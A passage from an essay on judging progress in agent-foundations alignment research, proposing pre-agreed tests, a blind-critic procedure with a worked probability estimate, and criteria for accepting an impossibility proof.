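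The method depends on the breaker's imagination, and a breaker can run out of counterexamples, as the models in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment did. A proposal can survive because it is sound, or because the breaker is tired or shares the builder's blind spots. The game also requires a training method to be safe in every story we can imagine. Perhaps no method is, and the game could then keep rejecting methods that would have worked well enough in the real world.

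### Tests to agree on beforehand

All of these measures leave room to reinterpret the results afterwards. One way to limit this is to decide in advance which observations would count for or against progress. Open Philanthropy partly did this in 2016, when it wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. But it didn't define "stronger", so nobody could say whether the one enthusiastic review it cited in 2017 met the standard. A sceptic and a defender of agent foundations could agree on more specific tests, with a date for each.

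| What to check | Would support the defender | Would support the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Use elsewhere | People outside the field solve a problem of their own with one of its concepts | Outsiders only comment on the concepts |
| Predictions about people or existing AI | A published prediction with a numerical threshold succeeds where a rival view expected failure | It fails, or nobody can state one |
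| Separate groups | Two groups reach definitions that someone proves equivalent | Their definitions keep diverging |
| Fresh critics | They find the known faults in old definitions but none in the new one | They find faults in the new one just as quickly |

The test with fresh critics addresses the worry that critics may lack the imagination to find a counterexample. Suppose critics who don't know the history are given a new definition mixed with ten old ones that have known faults, and they find the faults in eight of the ten. They would then miss a fault of similar difficulty about 20 percent of the time. If the new definition had a 50 percent chance of having such a fault before the test, and the critics find none, that chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent. Without the old definitions, their failure to find a fault would be much harder to interpret. Researchers would also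 have to register every definition they planned to submit, so that they couldn't drop the ones that failed without reporting them.

Defenders and sceptics of the field should also accept an impossibility proof, if one comes. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* criticises people for giving up on the field without showing that the task can't be done, and argues that either a refutation or a new direction would be welcome. For such a proof to settle anything, the two sides would have to agree in advance on which requirements can't be dropped, and that the proof's assumptions must hold for machines people might actually build.
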